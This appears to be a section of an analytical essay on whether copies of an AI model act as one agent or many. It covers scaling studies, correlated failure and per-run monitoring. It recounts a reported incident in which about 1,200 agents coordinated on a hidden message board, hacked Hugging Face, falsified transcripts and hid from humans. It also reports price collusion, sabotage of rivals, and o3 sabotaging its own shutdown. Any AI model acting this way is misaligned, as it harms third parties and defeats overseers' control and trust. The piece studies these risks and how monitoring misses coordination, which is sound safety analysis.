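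The same distinction applies to misuse. We should estimate how many fraudulent messages a criminal could send in a day by multiplying one instance's daily output by the number of instances the criminal can afford. But we should use Amdahl's formula to estimate how soon the criminal could produce one new piece of malicious software.

### The same tokens, spent on one agent or several

A group of instances usually does more computing than a single instance, and may do better for that reason alone. Tran and Kiela (2026) removed this advantage in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* by giving a single agent and several kinds of group the same budget of "thinking tokens", the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Each question required finding several facts in sequence, such as who directed a film and then where that director was born. In some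 groups, agents took successive steps or split the question into parts. In others, they debated, or answered separately and let a judge choose.

The single agent scored highest, or statistically tied for highest, at every budget except the smallest, which left too little room for useful reasoning. The differences were small. With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0 per cent correct across the models and question sets, compared with 38.0 per cent for the debating group.

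Tran and Kiela explain this with a theorem from information theory. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything in the single agent's context, and *M* the messages that group members pass on. The members produce *M* from *C*, so

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the same way, a summary of a medical file can't reveal more about the patient than the file does. An ideal reader of the whole context can therefore always do at least as well as a group that has only the messages.

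Real models overlook things in long or cluttered contexts, and Tran and Kiela point out that a well-organised group can match or outperform a single agent in those conditions. Their questions were also short enough for one agent to handle. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups does not fit into any model's context, so somebody has to divide it up. Their result is a good reason to doubt that five agents will reason better than one about a short question, but it is weak evidence about very large projects.

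Anthropic instead compared instances that coordinate with instances that work alone. It gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source programs. With the model Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Separate agents, each assigned to one part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million. That comes to about 100,000 tokens per flaw for the coordinated agents and 310,000 for the others. But the separate agents had to stay within the core code, and about half of the coordinated agents' finds lay outside it. Within the core code, the two groups used a similar number of tokens per flaw.

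Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists. The coordinated agents had built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, yet they missed nine that the separate agents found. An estimate of how many flaws "the model" can find would therefore depend heavily on how its instances were organised.

### How many instances are too many?

Several studies have looked for how many agents a group can have before adding more stops helping. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), groups running Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and worse with nine. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams of about eight agents used the fewest tokens per agent when building applications.

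How many instances can work together productively depends on the job, the software and the model. Seven or eight is not a general limit, since a thousand worked productively on Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game together. All the games were bad, and the proportion of proposed changes that reached the shared code fell as the teams grew. It fell steeply for two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, whose teams of 80 proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively and left most of them unresolved. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but largely by having each agent keep to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 got its changes accepted while its agents worked on shared files.

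The limit comes partly from how much a lead instance can read. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) expresses this as *Nm* ≤ *W*, where *N* is the number of agents, *m* the length of each report and *W* the amount the lead can read. A lead that can read a million tokens can take in 1,000 tokens from each of 1,000 helpers, but only 100 tokens, barely a paragraph, from each of 10,000. The Fermat team's shared database reduced this problem because each instance could look up what it needed, so the lead didn't have to read everything.

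### One failure or a thousand

Suppose 1,000 instances are running and each has a 0.1 per cent chance each day of a serious failure, such as deleting records it should have kept. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one instance fails on a given day is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. If the instances always fail together, the chance of any failure that day is only 0.1 per cent, but when one fails, all 1,000 do. The expected number of failures is one a day in both cases.

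Real systems probably lie between these extremes. Suppose one in ten of each instance's failures comes from something that affects every instance, such as a faulty update to their instructions, and the rest are independent.

| How failures arise | At least one instance fails | Ten or more fail | All 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 63% | 1 in 9 million | Practically never |
| One in ten from a shared cause | 59% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
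| Always together | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The shared cause hardly changes how often something goes wrong, but it makes a failure of ten or more instances about 900 times as likely. Someone who assumes that instances fail independently may therefore predict the number of ordinary incidents fairly well but be unprepared for the rare day when everything fails. Someone who treats the instances as one agent may take 0.1 per cent as the chance of trouble and expect one agent to do limited damage. This underestimates how often trouble occurs if failures are independent, and how much damage it does if they are shared.

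A good safety record can also mislead. If the instances always fail together, a company has a 69 per cent chance of seeing no failures in its first year (0.999³⁶⁵). If they fail independently, it would see at least one failure on most days. A year without failures would therefore rule out independence, but would be no reason to think that the expected number of failures was below one a day.

Anthropic's experiments have shown *correlated failure*, in which many instances go wrong together because they share weights, instructions or surroundings. In one, agents had to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded the system with automatic requests, up to 30 a second, to get their own jobs through. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million job requests. Frequent requests might have worked well for a single agent with the system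 to itself, but they failed here because so many agents used the same tactic.

In another experiment, the agents had to make something impressive. Each worked on its own project but could talk to the others. More than half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images by following rays of light) or a compiler that could compile its own code. Agents with similar projects ran into similar problems, even though they could have warned one another.

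These examples show strong common tendencies, but we can't infer from them how correlated serious failures are in everyday use. Instances working for different companies read different documents, though they may all receive the same update on the same morning.

Correlation weakens large groups of reviewers as well as pairs. If any two instances' judgements have correlation ρ, then averaging *N* of them reduces random error only as much as averaging this many independent judgements would:

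*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of ρ = 0.1, a thousand reviewers are worth about ten independent ones. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* concludes that reducing the correlation can be more useful than adding agents. A company might do this by using different models or giving each reviewer different material.

### Identical weights and rival tasks

Anthropic told three instances of the same model to rewrite one program in three different languages. Instances of every model in the test soon concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose. One planned to make its own program identify itself as a rival's so that the rival's monitoring software would leave it alone. Others gave up and left the rest to compete. Instances of the more capable Mythos models often locked their rivals out before starting to negotiate. Someone who counted the three instances as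 one agent because they had the same weights would have expected them to settle on a language and proceed.

The users would not always have wanted the truces either. In several runs with Mythos 5, the instances agreed to a contest over which language gave the fastest program. The Rust instance looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. When it won, the other two accepted the result and abandoned their own users' tasks.

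In a sense, all three instances had the same goal, "make sure that my version is the one in use", but at most one could achieve it. Their fight was a kind of conformity, since all three reacted to the same situation in much the same way.

In other settings, rivals behaved almost like one agent. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell goods in a simulated market, each aiming to maximise its own profit. They all paid the same wholesale price, so competition should have pushed their selling prices down towards it. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Even without a way to talk, they matched one another's public prices to the penny. A regulator would have predicted these prices far more accurately by counting one seller instead of eight competitors.

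But agents that behave alike do not always cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players do best jointly by cooperating but each is tempted to betray the other, the agents adopted the same strategy, betrayed one another at the same time and all ended up with less.

These situations were artificial, but the results suggest that the number of sets of weights isn't enough to predict whether instances will work together. It helps more to ask what each instance is trying to achieve, what it knows about the others, and whether one can succeed only if another fails.

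### When one agent is a fair approximation

A threat model describes what might cause harm, how, and to whom. In AI safety, threat models often feature a single AI that pursues some aim against its developer's wishes. People who use these models generally know that software can be copied, and they have reasonable grounds for leaving the copies out.

Suppose training has given a model the aim of preventing anyone from retraining it. Every instance then shares this aim and benefits when any other makes progress towards it, so they have little to fight over. If one instance writes down a plan, the others will probably find it convincing for the same reasons. If we want to know whether the model would resist retraining, it makes little difference whether we imagine one instance or a thousand. We often treat a government or an army as a single actor, although its members have much less in common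 than copies of a model do.

The approximation also simplifies the problem. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that even one advanced AI will behave as intended, so it makes sense to study the simplest case.

This defence works best for aims, which are only one part of the one-agent assumption. A threat model can assume that a thousand instances share one set of aims and still allow that they work in many places on many tasks at once. The defence also applies only if the shared aim is about the world, such as avoiding retraining. If each instance mainly wants to complete its own task, the turf war over the three languages is a better guide to how the instances will behave. Even instances that want the same thing can fail to pool what they know, as most groups did in Anthropic's experiment with facts divided among four agents.

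*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) raises a more fundamental objection, that a group of agents can develop dangerous abilities or goals that no member has. Errors that are tolerable in one agent can build up as agents pass work to one another, and agents that each serve their own user faithfully can still come into conflict if the users' interests differ. The paper divides the resulting failures into miscoordination (agents with the same goal fail to cooperate), conflict (agents with different goals fail to cooperate) and collusion (agents cooperate when we want them to compete).

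They also say that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, even though the systems will soon interact. This was truer in early 2025 than it is now, since Anthropic and others have begun to test groups. But the results mostly support the argument. No seller in the simulated market could have kept prices high alone, and no single agent overwhelmed the job queue.

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, extend the argument to risks that could affect much of society. They use imagined scenarios, such as AI agents that trade electricity and destabilise the market by all following one another. They call a system's behaviour "emergent" if it arises from interaction and we can't deduce it from the behaviour of the parts.

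That definition combines two separate claims. A group can have a property that no member has, and we may still be able to predict that property from the members. The flooded queue is an example. Anyone who had tested one agent, seen it send 30 requests a second, and known how many agents there were could have predicted the flood.

The turf war is a stronger case for testing groups. An instance that rewrites a program by itself has no rival to sabotage, so testing one instance would not have revealed the behaviour. Remedies may also have to apply to the group. Paliskara and colleagues found that agents sharing a budget did better with a designated leader and clear priorities. Group food orders went better when agents could not order until they had read their messages, and neither change altered the model's weights.

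The two sides disagree less than they may seem to. Hammond and colleagues exclude risks that could arise in essentially the same way from a single system, and they leave the general problem of aligning an AI's aims to other work. A single-agent threat model can be used to study what an AI would aim to do, but it is less suited to estimating how quickly the AI's instances could act, how many could fail at once, or what they would do to one another.

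### Telling a simplification from a bias

An analyst who writes "assume a single AI" may have decided that the copies don't matter for the question at hand, just as an economist can treat a household as one buyer while knowing that families argue about money. The one-agent assumption is a bias only if people make it without noticing, or keep making it where it leads them to wrong predictions. A published threat model with one AI in it could be either a deliberate simplification or an example of this bias.

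An experimenter could use two questions to distinguish analysts who treat a model as one agent as a deliberate simplification from those who do so out of bias. The first is whether a flaw from training would show up in every copy, and the second is how much work would continue after someone shut down one machine. Treating the model as one agent gives the right answer to the first question but the wrong answer to the second. Analysts who simplified on purpose should switch to counting copies for the second question, whereas biased analysts would still treat the model as one agent.

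Another test would be to remind half of the analysts, just before they make their estimates, that 1,000 instances are running. The reminder shouldn't affect the estimates of analysts who have already allowed for the copies. If it does change the estimates, the analysts had probably overlooked a fact they knew, like the students who passed a quiz about an imaginary supercomputer and then misremembered stories about it. To check that the analysts aren't just responding to a large number, the experimenter could include a question to which the number of instances is irrelevant.

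Time pressure might also help show whether analysts think of one agent by choice. If analysts in a hurry do this more often than those with time to spare, the difference would be hard to explain as a deliberate choice, although some people may simplify on purpose because they are in a hurry.

Any such test also needs to ask the same questions about a thousand human clerks, or a thousand copies of an ordinary accounting program. People may misjudge how much a thousand workers speed up a job, or how often at least one of them will make a rare mistake, because the arithmetic is unfamiliar. The comparison would show how much of the error comes from the arithmetic. Only an additional error about AI instances would support the idea that people are treating them as one agent.

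Existing documents could provide some evidence without an experiment. A careful threat model might specify when treating the AI as a single agent stops being a good approximation, or include the number of instances in its estimates of speed and damage. If the scenario describes one AI but the shutdown plan covers a thousand machines, the writers did not forget the copies.

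## What monitoring misses when each run is judged alone

A shutdown plan that covers a thousand machines is of little use if nobody notices that something is wrong on them. What overseers notice depends partly on the *unit of monitoring*, which is whatever they examine and judge as one thing. The unit might be a single action, a run (everything one instance does on one task), a customer's account, or the whole population of instances.

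OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) explains why the company began judging whole runs as well as single actions. During internal use, one model had got past a security check in a series of steps that each looked acceptable, so OpenAI built a monitor that considers what a run's actions add up to. Many runs can also add up to something that no single run reveals, but the post doesn't mention groups of runs. A day later, OpenAI announced that its own models had broken into another company's systems. Investigators later found that hundreds of runs had worked together to do it.

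### A hundred faint signs

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the runs in a large test are secretly working together. Each run then turns out to contain a faint sign of trouble, such as an unexplained visit to a shared folder. This sign is 1.1 times as likely if the runs are working together as it is if they aren't. By Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, each independent sign multiplies the odds by 1.1. After *n* signs,

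new odds = old odds × 1.1ⁿ

| Independent signs | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the runs are working together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.011% |
| 10 | 2.6 | 0.026% |
| 50 | 117 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 13,800 | 58% |
| 150 | 1.6 million | 99.4% |

An overseer who judges each of the hundred runs alone gets the result in the top row each time and reasonably dismisses it. An overseer who combined the signs from all hundred runs would think the runs were more likely than not working together.

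The signs are independent only if they have no common source apart from the trouble the overseer is looking for. If a faulty software update sends every run to the same folder, the hundred visits repeat one signal, and the multiplier stays near 1.1. An overseer who treated them as independent would put the chance of trouble at 58 per cent when it was still about 0.01 per cent, and might stop a harmless test.

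Runs without the sign are also evidence. Suppose the sign appears in 11 per cent of runs when they are working together and 10 per cent when they aren't. On average, 1,000 runs that aren't working together would produce about 100 signs. If the overseer finds exactly 100, the 900 clean runs slightly outweigh them, and the odds that the runs are working together fall by about 40 per cent. An overseer who saw only the suspicious runs would miss this.

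Sometimes no individual run contains a recognisable sign of a problem. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson describes a hacking group that split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. An overseer would have to put the tasks together to see what they were for. Anderson also cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that monitors that follow individual agents fail against this tactic.

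### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

In early July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had its own task, and OpenAI meant them to work separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an improvised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95 per cent of these ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

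Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents soon found a way to produce the right answer to any task without solving it. However, they expected the automated scorer to check how they had got the answer, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool it. The scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

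The board gave agents with separate contexts something like a shared memory. One agent running short of computing budget passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget, which then handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results might help the others.

They still didn't behave like a single agent. Some ignored requests to pause or overwrote one another's work. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 adopted digital signatures so others could check who had written a message. A few agents read the board and refused to take part. But Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) notes that agents considered telling a human in only six of about 1,300 transcripts, and no agent told one.

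People at OpenAI had seen parts of this long before the attack. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the first message between agents to 12 May, during a training run. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to agents using a message board in an ExploitGym test, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. In early July, the agents overloaded the service that hosted the board. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, but the leaders of that response did not know how significant the board was. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

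The main attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to the attack a day later. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) concludes from this delay that the company's monitoring was inadequate. When OpenAI made the connection, about eight weeks had passed since staff first saw the message board. Some people had noticed the coordination but failed to combine what they knew, much like the groups of agents in Anthropic's experiment with divided facts.

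### When "a model" became a group

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose AI was responsible. The disclosure blamed "an autonomous AI agent system" and referred to "the actor", but also mentioned "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes" (temporary isolated computers). Axios' headline, *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), mentioned only one agent.

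When OpenAI (2026) took responsibility on 21 July, it counted models by their weights, naming GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". The statement then slipped from plural to singular, saying that "the models" worked out that Hugging Face might have the answers and, in the next sentence, that "the model" went looking for them.

News reports varied in the same way. The Associated Press story *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own* (O'Brien, 2026) described a single "artificial intelligence system". *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) mentioned one model in the headline and several in the first sentence. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* mentioned two. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* already described "a group of OpenAI models" in late July.

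The public account changed on 5 August, when OpenAI researchers described the message board at a security conference. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* reported that many agents had left notes for one another and traded discoveries. After the investigations came out on 26 August, Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* described a "sprawling hierarchy" with a "new boss".

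The July wording is weak evidence that anyone had miscounted. Two was the right number of models, and reporters had not yet been told how many instances there were. OpenAI's responders knew more, since in the first hours of 20 July they had shut down 311 file stores that the agents used for messages. The next day's statement didn't mention messages between agents, but it presented its findings as preliminary, so caution could explain the omission.

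Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quotes someone who asked in July, "How did it rationalize its behavior?" The person seems to have had a single agent in mind. No single answer would have been right, because some agents decided that the attack was worthwhile and others decided that it was wrong.

The "boss" sent only about 10 per cent of the assignments on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues traced assignments back to it in nine of 30 randomly chosen runs, and other agents were the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face. The August wording could also lead readers to imagine an ordinary chain of command, so they might expect the attack to collapse if OpenAI stopped that one agent.

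### A missing monitor or a mistaken picture?

The incident is weak evidence that run-by-run monitoring misses groups, because the signs in individual runs were clear. One agent wrote "We've found other agents!" in its reasoning when it discovered the board. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors, which read a model's reasoning as it works, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate probably benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI studied the incident while improving its monitoring. Still, an overseer who read one of the right runs could have learned that something was wrong without combining a hundred of them.

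OpenAI said in its July statement that it had not enabled the protections it uses for deployed models because the test was meant to measure the models' full hacking ability. The monitors that read a model's reasoning weren't running on these tests either. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated them on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, which it considered riskier.

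Cost might also explain this choice. Engineers who knew that the agents could cooperate might have reviewed them one at a time because they couldn't afford anything better. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the work it monitors. Comparing runs with each other would be harder still, because most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, and 1,200 runs make 719,400 possible pairs. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of AI analysis in six days on OpenAI's premises, and they still expect they missed errors.

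Watching the places that runs share takes less work than reading every run. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and a simple count of how many runs were writing there might have raised an alarm. Both companies eventually detected the attack by watching shared systems. Hugging Face's software connected several security signals, and OpenAI's alert came from unusual account activity around the service that hosted the board. The work involved therefore seems a better explanation for not comparing transcripts than for failing to watch the board.

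Monitoring the places that runs share would also help when a run's own record is unreliable. Agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined. All the falsifications the researchers found were small tests. An overseer with only one transcript might not have recognised a more careful falsification, but the agents had discussed the technique with one another on the board.

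If a mistaken assumption contributed, it seems more likely to have been that the runs were independent than that they were all one agent. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents, which is a good reason to judge each one alone as long as the isolation works. Someone who thought of all the runs as one agent would have had more reason to combine the evidence from them. The mistake was to keep relying on the isolation after staff had seen agents communicating.

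OpenAI comes closest to admitting human-like expectations in its technical report, where it advises other organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks face "the attention and coordination limits of individual human attackers". People who planned defences around those limits may have been thinking of AI as if it were a person, or they may just have been planning for the attackers they had, who were people. Nothing OpenAI has published shows how its overseers pictured the agents before the incident.

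### Newport's objection to "swarms" and "civilizations"

The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, argues that much of the August coverage exaggerated what had happened. One podcast described "three consecutive secret AI civilizations" at OpenAI. Newport points out that an agent is a fairly simple program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and then carries it out. In his original account, the "swarm" was just a way of managing prompts. When a prompt becomes too long, the program can start a second loop for part of the job, like a subagent in Claude Code.

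On 1 September, Newport added a correction saying the investigation implied that OpenAI had run many hundreds of independent loops, with little or no delegation to helpers. The first version had assumed a few agents with their own helpers, so even a specialist trying not to sensationalize had pictured the wrong arrangement. We expect helpers to communicate with the agent that started them, but communication among these agents needs a different explanation because OpenAI had given them separate tasks and no approved way to talk.

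Newport's other argument still holds after the correction. The reasoning a model writes out doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. Models have also been trained on many stories about AI getting out of control, and may imitate them. So a few dramatic quotations are poor evidence of a unified mind with malicious intent.

Wijk and colleagues published before Newport raised this objection, but much of their evidence doesn't depend on the agents' reasoning. They could match messages on the board with the runs that wrote them and see what other agents did next. In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent held off running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO", then continued. That message seems to have affected what the first agent did, however we interpret its reasoning. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group achieved things that even a long-running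 agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone.

They also give some support to Newport's caution. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and warn that it may "exaggerate the impressiveness and coordination of agent activities". Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in, but we can't conclude that 90 per cent of all the instances would have joined if they had seen the board. Only a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched had found it. Anderson adds that they probably did so because they were already looking for ways to cheat, which may have made them easier to recruit.

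A reader pointed out to Newport that we can describe agents as having goals because it helps us predict what they will do. For instance, the agents would probably not have done much of what they did if they hadn't expected the scorer to check their methods. We could test that without deciding whether a language model has a mind. "Swarm" seems a fair description of a large group of loosely coordinated agents, but "civilization" suggests a permanence that this group didn't have. Many of its members, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment on 12 July, probably because an outside process shut them down.

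Anderson argues for taking such groups seriously because a group may lack a safety property that all its members have. For example, each agent might be easy to monitor while the group is not. Something in a shared environment could also cause correlated failures among agents that have no lasting hostile aim. Neither point depends on calling the group a "civilization." Anderson notes that the UK AI Security Institute separately found instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinating across test runs, so the problem is not limited to one company.

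Anderson also expects rogue groups to have more ambitious goals than individual agents, because an agent with an ambitious goal is more likely to need help. Anderson acknowledges that the evidence for this is mixed. The OpenAI agents looked for help when they got stuck, but they were still only trying to pass a test. Training offers no obvious remedy, because rewarding agents for cooperation may encourage them to collude, and training them to resist other agents may lead to more conflict.

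### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks in August while it strengthened its security. It now requires its monitors to cover all trial-and-error training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors flagging something worrying. If the alert is among the most severe, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the work if they can't.

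OpenAI has also put stronger barriers between runs and removed some of the services they shared. Its researchers are training models to distrust unauthorised instructions, because many of the agents had readily accepted assignments from strangers on the board.

Most of the new monitoring still examines one run at a time, but two changes apply to groups. Unauthorised coordination between agents or runs will trigger escalation, so staff who find another message board should have clearer instructions than the on-call team had in June. OpenAI is also building tools that can halt every test of a certain type or every test that uses a certain type of agent. These would help engineers avoid stopping one misbehaving instance while forty others carry on.

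A monitor that reads one run at a time can recognise an explicit request for help from another agent, and most of the messages in July were explicit. Future messages may be harder to spot. Anderson warns that if coordination earns agents higher rewards in training, adding a monitor to punish it may teach them to coordinate more subtly. The technical report doesn't describe a monitor that combines faint signs from many runs. Anderson also recommends running the monitor on a different model from the agents it watches, preferably one from a different family.

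## Deciding which AI is responsible when copies cause harm

Good monitoring can reveal that something has gone wrong without showing who is responsible. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates this with a story set in 2030. An assistant on someone's phone, a future version of Claude, offers to speed up the home internet connection. The user taps "Yes", and the assistant starts seventeen copies of itself. Some of them consult a service that runs on an OpenAI model. A cluster of small, cheap agents based on Qwen, an open-source model, probes the router and nearby access points, and the household's Alexa coordinates with them all. Twenty minutes later, Alexa announces that the connection can be 60 per cent better.

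Three months later, two FBI agents knock at the door. The home network has been using other people's connections, including a defence contractor's, which is a crime under US law. At least one AI had found routers with weak security and entered their default passwords. An agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" had approved one of the routes, but nobody knows whose agent it was. The Qwen agents stopped running months ago. The company behind MeshBoost, a mapping service they had consulted, insists that its AIs only pass on what users provide.

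Arbel and colleagues ask how many AI actors this story involves. The user's own Claudes could count as one actor, because they began as identical copies, or as eighteen, because each had its own task and memory.

### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues think the law needs two kinds of identity for AI. One of these, *thin identity*, ties an AI's action to a responsible human. In the story, a stranger might have manipulated an OpenAI model into hijacking home networks, with fifteen Qwen agents laying a trap for an innocent Claude. Or no one may have meant any harm, and one helper simply assumed that the routers were open to the public. An investigator can't judge whether anyone was malicious or careless without knowing whose agent did what. Banks face a similar problem with money laundering, which is why they have to check who their customers are. People who use AI agents may prefer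 to stay hard to trace, since even honest users risk being liable for an agent's mistakes.

*Thick identity* is what distinguishes one AI agent from another. Arbel and colleagues want the law to allow direct penalties against AI agents, such as confiscating money they control, which requires a way to determine which instances belong to which agent. They would treat a group of instances as one agent if it behaves as though it were pursuing one coherent set of goals, whether or not it is conscious.

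An example with identical twins, Anna and Betty, shows why it matters whether copies are counted as one agent or several. Suppose Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. But if each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes and take the punishment while Betty carries on. To deter the twins in the first case, a court has to treat them as two agents and punish the guilty one, while in the second it has to treat them as one agent and punish both.

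A little arithmetic makes the point more general. A penalty deters an agent that weighs costs and benefits only if

*p* × *F* × *w* > *g*

where *p* is the chance of a penalty, *F* its size, *g* what the agent gains by breaking the rule, and *w* how much the agent's own goals suffer for each dollar the penalised party loses. Suppose the gain is worth $100, the fine is $1,000 and the chance of getting caught is one in five. If the fine falls on the agent that broke the rule, *w* is 1 and the expected loss is $200, so breaking the rule doesn't pay. If it falls on somebody the agent doesn't care about, *w* is 0 and no fine is large enough.

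Instances of one model can resemble either pair of twins. The three instances that Anthropic told to rewrite a program in different languages were more like the first pair, because a setback for one helped the others. Instances that all wanted to prevent retraining would be more like the second. Counting by weights would therefore give the wrong target for the instances rewriting the program, as would counting by instance for those trying to prevent retraining.

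It is hard to find out whether a model's concern for itself extends to its copies. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt warned that the machine held "the only copy of you" and that the model would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models do care about their copies as they care about themselves. But the warning also said the shutdown would be permanent, which could matter to a model that cared nothing about copies. A cleaner test would change only the number of copies.

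### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose creating a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or *A-corp*, to avoid having to work out AIs' goals. Like an ordinary company, an A-corp could own property, make contracts and be sued. AIs would run it, but humans listed in a public register would own it.

An AI manager would hold the A-corp's master key, a secret code for signing its decisions. The manager could issue more limited passes to other instances. One instance might be allowed to inspect network settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100. A bank would check the pass against the register and not need to know whether it was dealing with the same instance as yesterday. Anything an AI did with a valid pass would count as the A-corp's own act, so the A-corp could not blame a rogue instance.

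This would provide thin identity, because investigators could trace a pass to the A-corp and then to its owners. The owners would normally risk only their investment, but courts could make them pay more if, for instance, they had given the A-corp too little money to cover likely damages or ordered the wrongdoing themselves.

The argument for thick identity is more ambitious. An AI needs resources, above all computing power, to achieve almost any goal, and the A-corp would hold them. An AI manager would therefore share control only with AIs it trusted to pursue the same goals. Suppose one instance of Claude has to book a flight to Istanbul and another a flight to Copenhagen for the same user. If the first holds the key, it might let the second look up taxis to the airport but not buy tickets. An A-corp whose managers trusted the wrong AIs would lose its money and close. Arbel and colleagues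 expect each surviving A-corp to behave like a single agent with coherent goals, even if nobody outside knows how many instances it contains.

The argument depends on AIs having lasting goals. An instance whose only goal is to finish a twenty-minute job loses nothing if a court fines the A-corp three months later. A longer-lived manager could restrain such helpers to protect its own resources, but somebody would have to make sure that the manager has lasting goals.

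An AI running an A-corp must judge what other AIs want. Arbel and colleagues accept that AIs may misjudge this, or even misjudge their own goals, and rely on bankruptcy to remove the A-corps that get it wrong. The agents in OpenAI's ExploitGym test readily took assignments from strangers, which is a discouraging sign. But they had no property to lose, so the test doesn't show how they would behave if they did.

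Bankruptcy removes A-corps that waste money, but one that profits from harming strangers and is seldom caught could do well. Limited liability makes this worse. If the A-corp in the earlier example owned only $50, its expected loss from a $1,000 fine would be $10, far less than the $100 gain. Making the owners of underfunded A-corps pay would help if they had money and a court could reach them. An AI might also divide its activities among many small A-corps. Arbel and colleagues think the cost of registering and funding each one would discourage this, but that depends on how much the AI could gain.

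The A-corp scheme might not have solved the crime in Arbel and colleagues' own story either, because a neighbour's router lets in anyone with the password, whether or not an A-corp authorised them. Arbel and colleagues recognise that market pressure can't protect strangers who never chose to deal with an AI. They would eventually require AIs to use A-corps for public-facing actions, and businesses to check that they do. That would make honest agents easier to trace, but it wouldn't stop an unregistered agent from using a default password.

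A-corps would also be a poor guide to correlated failure, because a thousand of them with different owners and separate bank accounts might all run on the same model.

Arbel and colleagues expect some readers to object that penalties work on people because people feel fear and pain. They reply that the scheme assumes nothing about feelings, only that AIs act in ways that tend to bring about particular results and will change their approach when it is penalized. This answers the objection well. It also helps that the A-corp is meant to make a group of instances into one lasting actor with shared funds, rather than assuming the group already is one.

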